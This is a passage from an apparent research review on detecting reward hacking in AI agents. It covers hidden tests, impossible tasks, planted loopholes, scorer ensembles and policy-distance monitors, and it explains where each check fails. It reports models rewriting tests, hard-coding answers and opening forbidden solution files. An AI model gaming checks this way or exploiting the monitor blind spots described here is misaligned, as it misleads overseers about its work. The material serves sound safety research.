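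Adding more auditors helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)c), where n is the number of judges and c is the correlation. This gives about 3.5 for the ten judges, and the result would stay below 5 even if a developer added many more judges with the same correlation. Using a different type of judge does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of automatic judge.

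However, some evidence suggests that a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding.

An overlap of 16% does not show that the judges' errors were independent, though. If two judges each erred on 10% of items at random, both would be wrong on about 5% of the items that either got wrong, so 16% would be well above chance. If they each erred on 30%, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 18%. The study also identified a common mistake in which a judge treats partial evidence as proof that the work fully meets a requirement. This matters for specification gaming because an agent that produces something resembling the requested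 result could benefit from the mistake.

An auditor's errors become more dangerous when its verdicts affect training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a language model against deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every attempt. With a verifier that erred towards accepting bad work, the true reward was lower in every repeated run than with training on the exact reward. Another lenient verifier, built differently, lowered it even more. Li and colleagues warn that the same could happen with audits, because a model could learn to exploit any blind spot in the stronger check.

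Auditors can also raise false alarms, which may outnumber correct flags when gaming is rare, so flagged outputs need a second check. For two of the models in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, people checked all 63 automatic verdicts of gaming against the run records and confirmed every one.

Developers can look for missed cases by planting known ones. The same researchers inserted the expected answer into runs that their detector had cleared. The detector then flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing the agent did supported the answer, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 in which code had produced it. The test covers only that form of gaming, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would handle a different exploit.

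### Hard cases and the cost of looking

Some outputs are too hard to judge in the time available, or leave too little evidence for a verdict. Dropping them from the sample can bias the result, since outputs that are hard to check may also be more likely to be gamed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports this problem for Google's Gemini. Confirmed gaming made up 25.8% of all Gemini's runs and 36.2% of those with a verdict. If every run without a verdict had been gamed, the rate would have been 54.6% of all runs. The paper reports the full range between the lowest and highest figures because the missing verdicts were unlikely to be random.

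Audits take time, which limits how many can be done even when the outputs are clear. If an engineer needs an hour to check each program, 60 audits take a week and a half of full-time work, and the 3,000 needed to find gaming at a rate of 0.1% take about a year and a half. A new version of the model may need a new sample, because the share of its successes that are gamed can differ.

Teams can save time by letting an automatic monitor choose which outputs people read, but they learn little about what the monitor missed. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, people reviewed only the solutions that a language model or another automatic check had flagged. The researchers assumed the rest were honest, so they describe the rate of gaming they measured as a lower bound.

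Auditing a small random sample of the unflagged outputs would add an upper limit on the number of gamed outputs. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs, and audits find that 40 of those are gamed. If auditors also check 60 of the other 900 at random and find no gaming, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 900, or 45 outputs, are gamed. The gamed share of all accepted outputs is then between 4% and about 8.5%, an estimate that requires 160 audits instead of 1,000.

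## Automated checks that are not part of the reward

Audits take people's time, so developers also look for programs that can check every output. Such a program helps only if it measures something the reward leaves out. It can run tests the agent never saw, change the problem, watch a deliberately planted loophole, or compare the reward with a second score.

### Tests the agent never sees

A developer can split a programming task's tests into a visible group, which determines the reward, and a hidden group, which does not. If a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, its reward was probably too high.

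*EvilGenie* tried this with 154 difficult contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, the visible test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit any of these files, so it could copy expected answers into its code or change the tests. The researchers withheld a random 30% of the test cases, up to 10 per problem, without telling the agents.

Three coding agents from 2025 submitted 14 solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classed seven of them as reward hacking. Three others used heuristics that gave the right answer in many cases but did not solve the general problem. The remaining four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case.

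All 14 solutions were wrong, so a user who needed working code would want to reject every one. Developers still need to know the cause, because better tests would deal with the honest mistakes, but hard-coded answers point to a problem in how the agent behaves. For this reason, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) warns against counting every such failure as reward hacking.

The hidden tests also missed some cases of gaming. Three heuristic solutions from Anthropic's Claude Code passed them because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. On nine problems whose tests were faulty or accepted only one of several right answers, another three solutions gamed the task and passed every hidden test.

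Adding more hidden tests catches more shortcuts, but it also catches more honest mistakes. Suppose a shortcut always answers 0 for large inputs, and 0 is the right answer 90% of the time. It passes 10 hidden tests with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and almost never passes 100. An honest attempt that gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs fails at least one of 10 tests about 10% of the time, and at least one of 100 tests about 63% of the time. Counting failures helps tell them apart, since out of 100 tests the shortcut fails about 10 and the honest attempt about 1. In *EvilGenie*, each of the honest attempts failed only one hidden test.

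### A task with an exact true score

Khalifa and colleagues built a task in which a program can check the true objective exactly. The model receives several numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a given target. One file holds the problem and a space for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test returns "True", even if the model has rewritten the test. A separate program computes the true reward, which is not used in training, by checking the answer against the original numbers and target.

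Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly on the proxy. Two learned to game it, and the rest got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained models that had not gamed the proxy on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions, fewer than 200, had passed the test by cheating. Several of these models then began to game the test during reinforcement learning. One ended with a gaming rate above 96%, while another stayed close to zero.

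The cheating solutions had entered the data because the filter kept every solution with a proxy reward of 1. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered by the true reward instead, gaming stayed near zero throughout training, and the model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of how training responds to a verifier's mistakes. Either training tolerates the mistakes and any gaming comes from the starting model, or training amplifies gaming that starts out rare. The arithmetic task gives some support to both, since most models did not invent the exploit, but several quickly came to use it much more often once they had examples.

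The exploit also changed form on new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden, and used a language model to distinguish gaming from honest mistakes. For one model, 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were gamed before this training and 38% afterwards. That model had learned to rewrite the test file in the arithmetic task, but on the new problems it gamed the tests by copying expected answers into its code. A program that checked for edits to the test file would have caught the original exploit but not the new one.

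### Held-out reward that lags behind

A developer can also look for gaming in the learning curves, without examining any outputs. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, compare the reward on training problems with the reward on held-out problems. They fit each curve with a starting level R₀ and a final level R∞, and define its progress as

u = (R − R₀)/(R∞ − R₀),

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the training reward is rising from 0.2 to 0.8 and has reached 0.65, so its progress is 0.75. If the held-out reward is rising from 0.2 to 0.6 and has reached 0.4, its progress is 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues treat this gap of 0.25 as a sign of reward hacking.

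They also compare how fast the two rewards approach their final levels. If the gap between a reward R and its final level R∞ shrinks exponentially, −log(R∞ − R) rises in a straight line whose slope is the speed. The ratio of the held-out slope to the training slope should be near 1. A ratio near 0 means that the held-out reward has stalled while the training reward is still improving.

Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on arithmetic word problems with GRPO. With groups of 4 attempts, the held-out reward of two models lagged throughout training. Groups of 16 reduced the lag, and for the third model the ratio stayed at about 1 through most of training.

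This is weak evidence of gaming. The researchers did not inspect the outputs, and a model can lag on new problems just because it has memorised parts of the old ones. They also recorded held-out results only every 100 steps. With groups of 4, where the lag was largest, the fitted formula described most held-out curves poorly.

Measuring each curve against its own final level can hide a gap. Suppose both rewards rise together from 0.2 to 0.5, and then the held-out reward stops while the training reward continues to 0.8. When they separate, the held-out reward has completed its full rise and the training reward only half of its own, so the held-out reward appears to be ahead.

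A more basic limit is that the held-out problems in this experiment use the same answer check as the training problems. New problems can expose memorised answers, but an agent that has learned to rewrite a test file can usually do the same on a new problem, so the training and held-out rewards would rise together.

Held-out problems may also be too similar to the training problems to show how much a model has learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, found that training on a benchmark's training problems gave almost the same score as training directly on its test problems. The models had more trouble when the problems changed in type or difficulty or involved counterfactual situations.

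### The same problem with different names

A small change to a problem can show whether an answer depends on something it should not. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains and told them which trains were eastbound. The models had to write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule sorted the listed trains correctly, so a model could pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

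The researchers' test renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other attributes, then applies the model's original answer to the renamed problem. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that includes "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. The test uses only the model's final answer, so outside researchers can run it on commercial models whose reasoning and internal workings they can't see.

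Each model attempted 1,000 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced 4 answers that passed the original check but failed after renaming, and the smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368, half of them on the hardest 250 problems. GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 at its highest. Some of these answers were lists disguised as rules, such as one that called a train eastbound if it contained any of several named cars, and these also failed after renaming.

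Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to training with automatic verifiers, because models without such training never took it. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and two open models that did have this training, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, took no shortcuts either.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on the original check and the other on the renamed problems. In the first run, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

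Renaming misses any shortcut that does not use names. Instead of listing the eastbound trains by name, a model could list a full description of each one, such as "a short red car and a long blue car" or "three green cars". If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, this answer passes before and after renaming, although it is still only a list. To catch it, a developer would have to test the answer on new trains.

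Developers also need a way to change the task without changing the right answer. This is easy for a logic puzzle but much harder for a task such as improving a website. Helff and colleagues tested the method only on the train problems, so how well it works on other tasks is unknown.

### Tasks that no one can pass honestly

Hidden tests and altered problems have to separate real successes from gamed ones. An impossible task has no real successes, so a high score on it is evidence of gaming.

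*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes impossible tasks from two existing sets of programming problems. One version changes the expected answer of a single test, so that a test for a prime-number function might require it to reject 7. Another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell models to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.

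A language model altered the tests, and some of its changes did not work. For bug-fixing tasks from real software, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the known correct solution and on the unrepaired code. They discarded a task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They had no standard solutions for the contest problems, so they could not check those.

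GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or created an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. One model wrote code that tracked the number of calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

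The set-up strongly affected these rates. When models could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. A few attempts still passed impossible tasks with the tests hidden, most of them apparently by writing code flexible enough to handle unexpected requirements, so passing an impossible task does not prove gaming.

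The rates show how models behave when an honest attempt can't pass, so they don't estimate how often models game ordinary tasks, most of which have a legitimate solution. Some ways of passing are also less worrying than others. As *EvilGenie* points out, a programmer might welcome a correction to a faulty test, although here the correction broke an explicit instruction.

### Loopholes planted on purpose

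A planted loophole can serve as a check in tasks that the agent can also complete honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) adds such loopholes to 21 text games. A program handles all the agent's actions and records any use of the loophole. In some single-player games, the agent can find the answer in a hidden file or exploit a bug in the rules, such as one that allows a large disk on a small one in the Tower of Hanoi. In two-player games, it can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent reads.

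Twelve models played each game in five runs of three rounds. The table covers five of the models and gives the share of runs in which each model used each loophole at least once.

| Model | Hidden answer | Bug in the rules | Reading the opponent's instructions | Inserting text for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
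| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

A low rate in one column is weak evidence of low rates in the others. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited a bug in 28% of its runs on games with a planted bug. There were only five such games, so the 28% comes from about 25 runs, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 14% to 48%.

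Roth, Bercovich and Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 realistic tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Each task has an extra folder with the reference solution and the tests, and the operating system logs every access to these files. When given no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the folder in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files reduced it to zero.

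Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro responded differently. Its rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and it still used the folder in 16.3% of tasks when the instructions told it not to read the folder. The researchers consider the general warning the most realistic condition because developers do not usually know in advance which exploit an agent will find.

These logs reliably record which files the agent opened, but opening a file is not always gaming. A note in the folder explains that the files are for validating the benchmark but does not explicitly forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, which contained the full solution, then disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task. In the text games, a weak player might also trigger a bug by accident. Repeated behavior is less likely to be accidental, and Roth and colleagues found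 that in a series of word games, models that had opened the hidden answer once nearly always did so again.

An agent can also game a task without touching the planted files, so Roth, Bercovich and Efroni treat the rates as lower bounds. Comparisons with other benchmarks suggest that the true rates could be much higher. In their tests, four recent models gamed 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 used the planted folder more often than the other three models but had the lowest rate of gaming on the impossible tasks.

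The benchmarks also differ on how task difficulty affects cheating. Agents used planted loopholes more often when the task was harder, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat. An agent can open a file with the answer without that understanding, which could explain the difference.

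### Several scorers with the same mistake

Some tasks have no tests to hide, and the reward comes from a model trained to score outputs. For these tasks, developers can train several such models, called an ensemble, and look for outputs on which the models disagree. Disagreement often means that an output is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may be unreliable.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains an agent that keeps several value estimates for each action. Several annotators also rate each action. The more the estimates or the ratings vary, the less the reward counts during training. In small gridworlds, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The annotators were simulated, so the result does not show how the method would handle human ratings.

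The method assumes that the average error in the reward stays below a limit that rises with disagreement among the scorers. If the scorers agree closely, the error should therefore be small. The assumption fails when they all make the same mistake.

Suppose each scorer overrates a gamed output by b + e, where b is the same for all of them and e varies independently from one to the next, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the developer averages n scorers, the expected squared error is

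b² + σ²/n.

The disagreement between scorers depends only on σ, because the shared error b raises all their scores equally. With b = 2 and σ = 1, the expected squared error of the average score is 4.2 for 5 scorers and 4.01 for 100. The typical spread is about 1 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the shared error. Using the lowest score instead of the average removes more than half of the error in this example, but with 5 scorers the lowest score is still about 0.8 too high on average.

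Training data is one source of shared error. If annotators consistently preferred confident answers, every scorer trained on their ratings will tend to learn the same preference. Using different random starting points mainly changes the scores of outputs that the examples barely cover. Adding annotators who share the preference does not help, because their ratings will agree. In the boat race, five critics trained on the same points would all give the loop a high value.

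Scorers can also share errors because they started from similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that even language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

A scorer of a different type from the reward may make errors that are more independent of the reward's errors. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that supplemented automatic checks with a model of human preferences, or with a language model that judged whether a response met the intent of the request. A program that counts words and a model that judges intent are unlikely to fail for the same reason. However, developers have to run the second model throughout training, which takes extra memory and computing time.

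### Editing outputs to test the scorer

An evaluator stress test needs only one scorer, which scores an output before and after an edit that should not affect the score. The system Wahi described, which learned its judge's preferred vocabulary, would be a good candidate for this test. If rewording an explanation without changing its content lowered the score, the judge was rewarding the wording.

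The same edit would expose the verifier in Egashira and colleagues' experiment that accepted any response containing "Certainly", because deleting the word from a wrong answer would turn a pass into a failure. *Wrong the Same Way* mentions a more extreme weakness, in which language-model judges accepted non-word symbols or generic phrases that usually introduce reasoning.

Harmless edits cannot expose every kind of gaming. If a sorting program returns stored answers to the tests, renaming its variables leaves the score unchanged, just as it would for a program that sorts correctly. In this case, a developer can learn more by damaging a correct program so that it sorts only the lists in the tests, then checking whether it still passes. If it does, the verifier does not distinguish sorting from memorisation.

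Developers can run some automated checks before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to the verifiers themselves. Fuzzing is a software testing method that tries many varied inputs to find faults. Any wrong answer that the verifier accepts is an exploit that a model could later learn. One such fault is treating printed text as evidence that a program works. However, fuzzing finds only the faults that its inputs trigger, and a model in training may try things that the developers did not.

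The published accuracy of a system that combines several automated checks can mislead developers who can't run all of them. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a system with six detectors. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, it caught 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. But two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so developers who have no measurement of the true objective could not use them. The combined figures don't show how well the other four would do without them.

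### When a check becomes part of training

Developers who find a check that catches gaming have an obvious reason to add it to the reward. Suppose the original reward accepts 500 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, and a new check rejects 95 of the wrong ones. Requiring outputs to pass both lowers the share of accepted outputs that are wrong from about 17% to 1%. However, the 5 remaining wrong outputs still earn the full reward, and training can make outputs like them more common.

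The check also stops being an independent signal, because it and the reward now act as a single, stricter verifier. The limit that Moya and colleagues proved applies to this verifier too, so its verdicts cannot be used to identify which of the outputs it accepts are gamed.

Hidden tests are independent of the visible ones only to the extent that they cover different inputs. The heuristics in *EvilGenie* passed both the visible and hidden tests because both came from the same incomplete set of tests. Even when hidden tests are kept out of the reward, they can lose their value if developers use them to choose between versions of a model. If each version that games its tasks has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests by luck, and developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

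Altered problems have a similar weakness. In Helff and colleagues' second training run, the gap between the two checks stayed near zero, which shows that the model did not learn to list trains by name. The model could still have learned to list descriptions of the trains, which both checks would accept.

Checking whether an agent uses a planted loophole depends less on the reward, because the check records an action rather than a score. But if training penalises an agent for opening a particular folder, the agent may learn only to avoid that folder. Developers would need to test the agent with loopholes that were not used in training.

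Scorers trained on the same data are probably the least independent to begin with, and training a model on their scores can make their errors overlap more. A method that lowers the reward when scorers disagree does not lower it when they are all wrong in the same way, so training favours outputs that cause these shared errors.

Still, training against a check can reduce gaming beyond the cases it covers. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward whenever a model gamed the arithmetic task. All three penalties brought gaming below 20%, and the model's honest success rate kept improving. A strict instruction not to modify the tests also suppressed gaming, but honest success fell to zero. On the separate programming problems, which the penalty did not cover, stronger penalties reduced gaming from 38% to as little as 15%, well above the 3% measured before this training.

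A larger penalty might have been more effective, because even with 0.75 subtracted, a gamed answer earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned 0. GRPO's group scoring cancels the penalty unless the group also contains an honest success, as with the crash penalty in Dai and colleagues' robot run. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring gamed answers below failures.

A check can become less reliable even when it is kept out of training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against a language-model monitor sometimes weakened a separate probe for deception, which reads a model's internal activity. Training against the probe could also weaken the monitor. Developers who rely on a held-out check therefore need to test it again after training, using new outputs that people have labeled as real or gamed.

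## Measuring distance from trusted behaviour

Hidden tests and planted loopholes require some idea of how an agent might cheat. A developer without that knowledge may still have an older or smaller agent whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable. A monitor can compare a new agent with this trusted policy and raise an alarm when the two behave very differently. The comparison does not use the reward, so a high score does not affect it.

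### Comparing actions and comparing states

One approach is to take a state that the new agent has reached and compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action there. Another is to compare how often the two policies visit each state. Researchers call this distribution of visits a policy's occupancy measure.

Both approaches require measuring how much two probability distributions differ. The table lists four common measures, where P is the new policy's distribution and Q is the trusted policy's. In the example, a trusted boat at a junction steers for the finish 90% of the time and for the lagoon 10%, and a new boat does the reverse.

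| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | Σ P ln(P/Q) | 1.76 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint, (P + Q)/2 | 0.37 |
| Hellinger distance | ½ Σ (√P − √Q)² | 0.40 |
| χ² (chi-squared) divergence | Σ (P − Q)²/Q | 7.1 |

All four are zero when the distributions are the same. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed about 0.69, and this form of the Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1. The other two have no upper limit, and χ² becomes especially large when the new agent often does something the trusted policy rarely does.

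### Nine imperfect rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt introduced the idea of using such distances to detect reward hacking. They built nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. To see how gaming depends on ability, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

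| Setting | How the proxy differed from the true reward | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
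| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so a trend drawn from smaller networks would not have predicted the fall.

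The clearest example is a car that must merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and all 21 would travel at 20 metres per second after the merge. If the last car stays on the ramp, the others can drive at 22, and the average rises to about 21 even though one passenger never arrives.

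A lower true reward was not always an obvious failure. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but gave more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues counted this as a drop in true reward because they took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment.

### The Polynomaly task

Pan and colleagues used these agents to build Polynomaly, a test for monitors. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must classify the unknown one as acceptable or problematic. The trusted policy has a small or medium-sized network and earns a reasonable true reward, though not the highest possible.

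Their own detectors work in three steps:

1. Run the unknown policy 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the epidemic.
2. At regular intervals, compare the action probabilities of the two policies in the state that the unknown policy has reached.
3. Use the mean of these distances as the policy's score, or use their range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest.

The researchers assessed the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random scores give 50% on average.

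| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

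No detector worked well everywhere. With the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence, AUROC ranged from 45.2% to 88.9% and was barely better than chance on the highway proxy that produced the parked car. The range of the divergence did much better than the mean in the epidemic simulation, perhaps because the larger networks differed mainly in when they tightened restrictions, and averaging over the whole run can hide a brief difference. But a developer with no labelled examples would not know which detector to use.

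The samples are also very small. The epidemic task has 6 problematic policies and 7 acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so an AUROC of 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 pairs correctly. With so few policies, random scores would give AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. These scores overstate how well the detectors work. In the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824, but flagging all ten policies would give the same score. The labels probably also made detection easier, since one of the researchers sorted the policies by true reward and the benchmark left out the ambiguous ones.

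No later study appears to have published scores on Polynomaly. On different data, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that a set of detectors designed for reward hacking beat established anomaly detection methods by 10.4 to 14.7 percentage points in F-1 score. The set appears to be Shihab and colleagues' six-detector system, so some of the advantage may come from the two detectors that use the true objective.

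### How small differences in action add up

Polynomaly's detectors compare actions, but two policies with similar actions can end up in very different places. Suppose a boat passes 50 openings to a lagoon that has no way out. At each opening, the trusted boat turns in with probability 0.1% and the new boat with probability 5%. The Hellinger distance between their actions is only about 0.02 at each opening, and it is zero inside the lagoon, where either boat can only circle. Yet the trusted boat ends up in the lagoon in about 5% of races and the new boat in about 92%. A monitor that compared where the boats end up would measure a distance of about 0.52.

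In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found the same effect in the insulin simulator, with a proxy that rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one stays close to it in actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They also proved that for any penalty based on the usual measures of action distance, whatever its scale, there is an environment in which some policy gets a higher proxy reward than the trusted one even after the penalty, but a lower true reward.

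### What distance in visited states guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Average speed meets this condition in normal traffic, because cars usually move faster when commutes are short. The correlation no longer holds when a car parks on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do.

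Their bound on the new policy's improvement over the trusted one is

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy, and χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 2.25, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.9)/0.8, or 0.125. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

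The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, and defining the mismatch as the proxy reward minus r times the true reward. Under the trusted policy, the mismatch has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise that mean only by changing how often it visits each state and takes each action. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to the standard deviation of the mismatch times √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

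To use the guarantee, developers still need audits, because estimating r requires true rewards for a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. If the new policy does anything the trusted policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

They tested the idea by using distance as a penalty in training. A large simulator has too many states to list, so they estimated χ² with a classifier trained to distinguish one policy's visits from the other's. The table shows the true reward in three of their five settings. Numbers closer to zero are better.

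| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that came from training on the proxy alone. In the epidemic and insulin settings, only the penalty on visited states and actions improved on the trusted policy. These results are for the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. The experiments used distance to constrain training, so they do not show how well it would work as a monitor.

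The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt. The prompt does not depend on the policy, so the distance in visited states and actions equals the average distance in responses. The distinction matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their earlier actions affect their later inputs.

### Large rewards close to the reference

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings commonly add a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty may not prevent gaming if the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily close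 to zero.

The policy in the proof behaves like the reference nearly all the time but, on rare occasions, collects an enormous error. Suppose the reference exceeds an error of t with probability 1/t³. The new policy raises this probability to 10/t and changes nothing else, which adds at least 10 points to the average reward because 10/t × t = 10. The table shows how the distance changes as t grows. For comparison, one column assumes that the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ.

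| Error size, t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence | KL divergence with exponential tail | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in reward stays at 10 or more. With the exponential tail, the same gain always costs a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness also affects KL divergence between visited states, so changing what the monitor compares does not remove it. Using χ² does help in this example, because it grows as the gamed episodes become rarer and more extreme. (If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, χ² can shrink too.)

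A monitor could also examine episodes one at a time. In the last row, a gamed episode is a billion times more likely under the new policy than under the reference. The average divergence is small only because 999 of every 1,000 episodes are ordinary.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A pass-or-fail reward rules out this effect, because no single pass can earn more than 1. Limiting the reward can cause other problems, though. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its designers capped the penalty for them.

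They also tested two open reward models, whose scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for text with an unusually high score, but using the best result in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed extreme errors.

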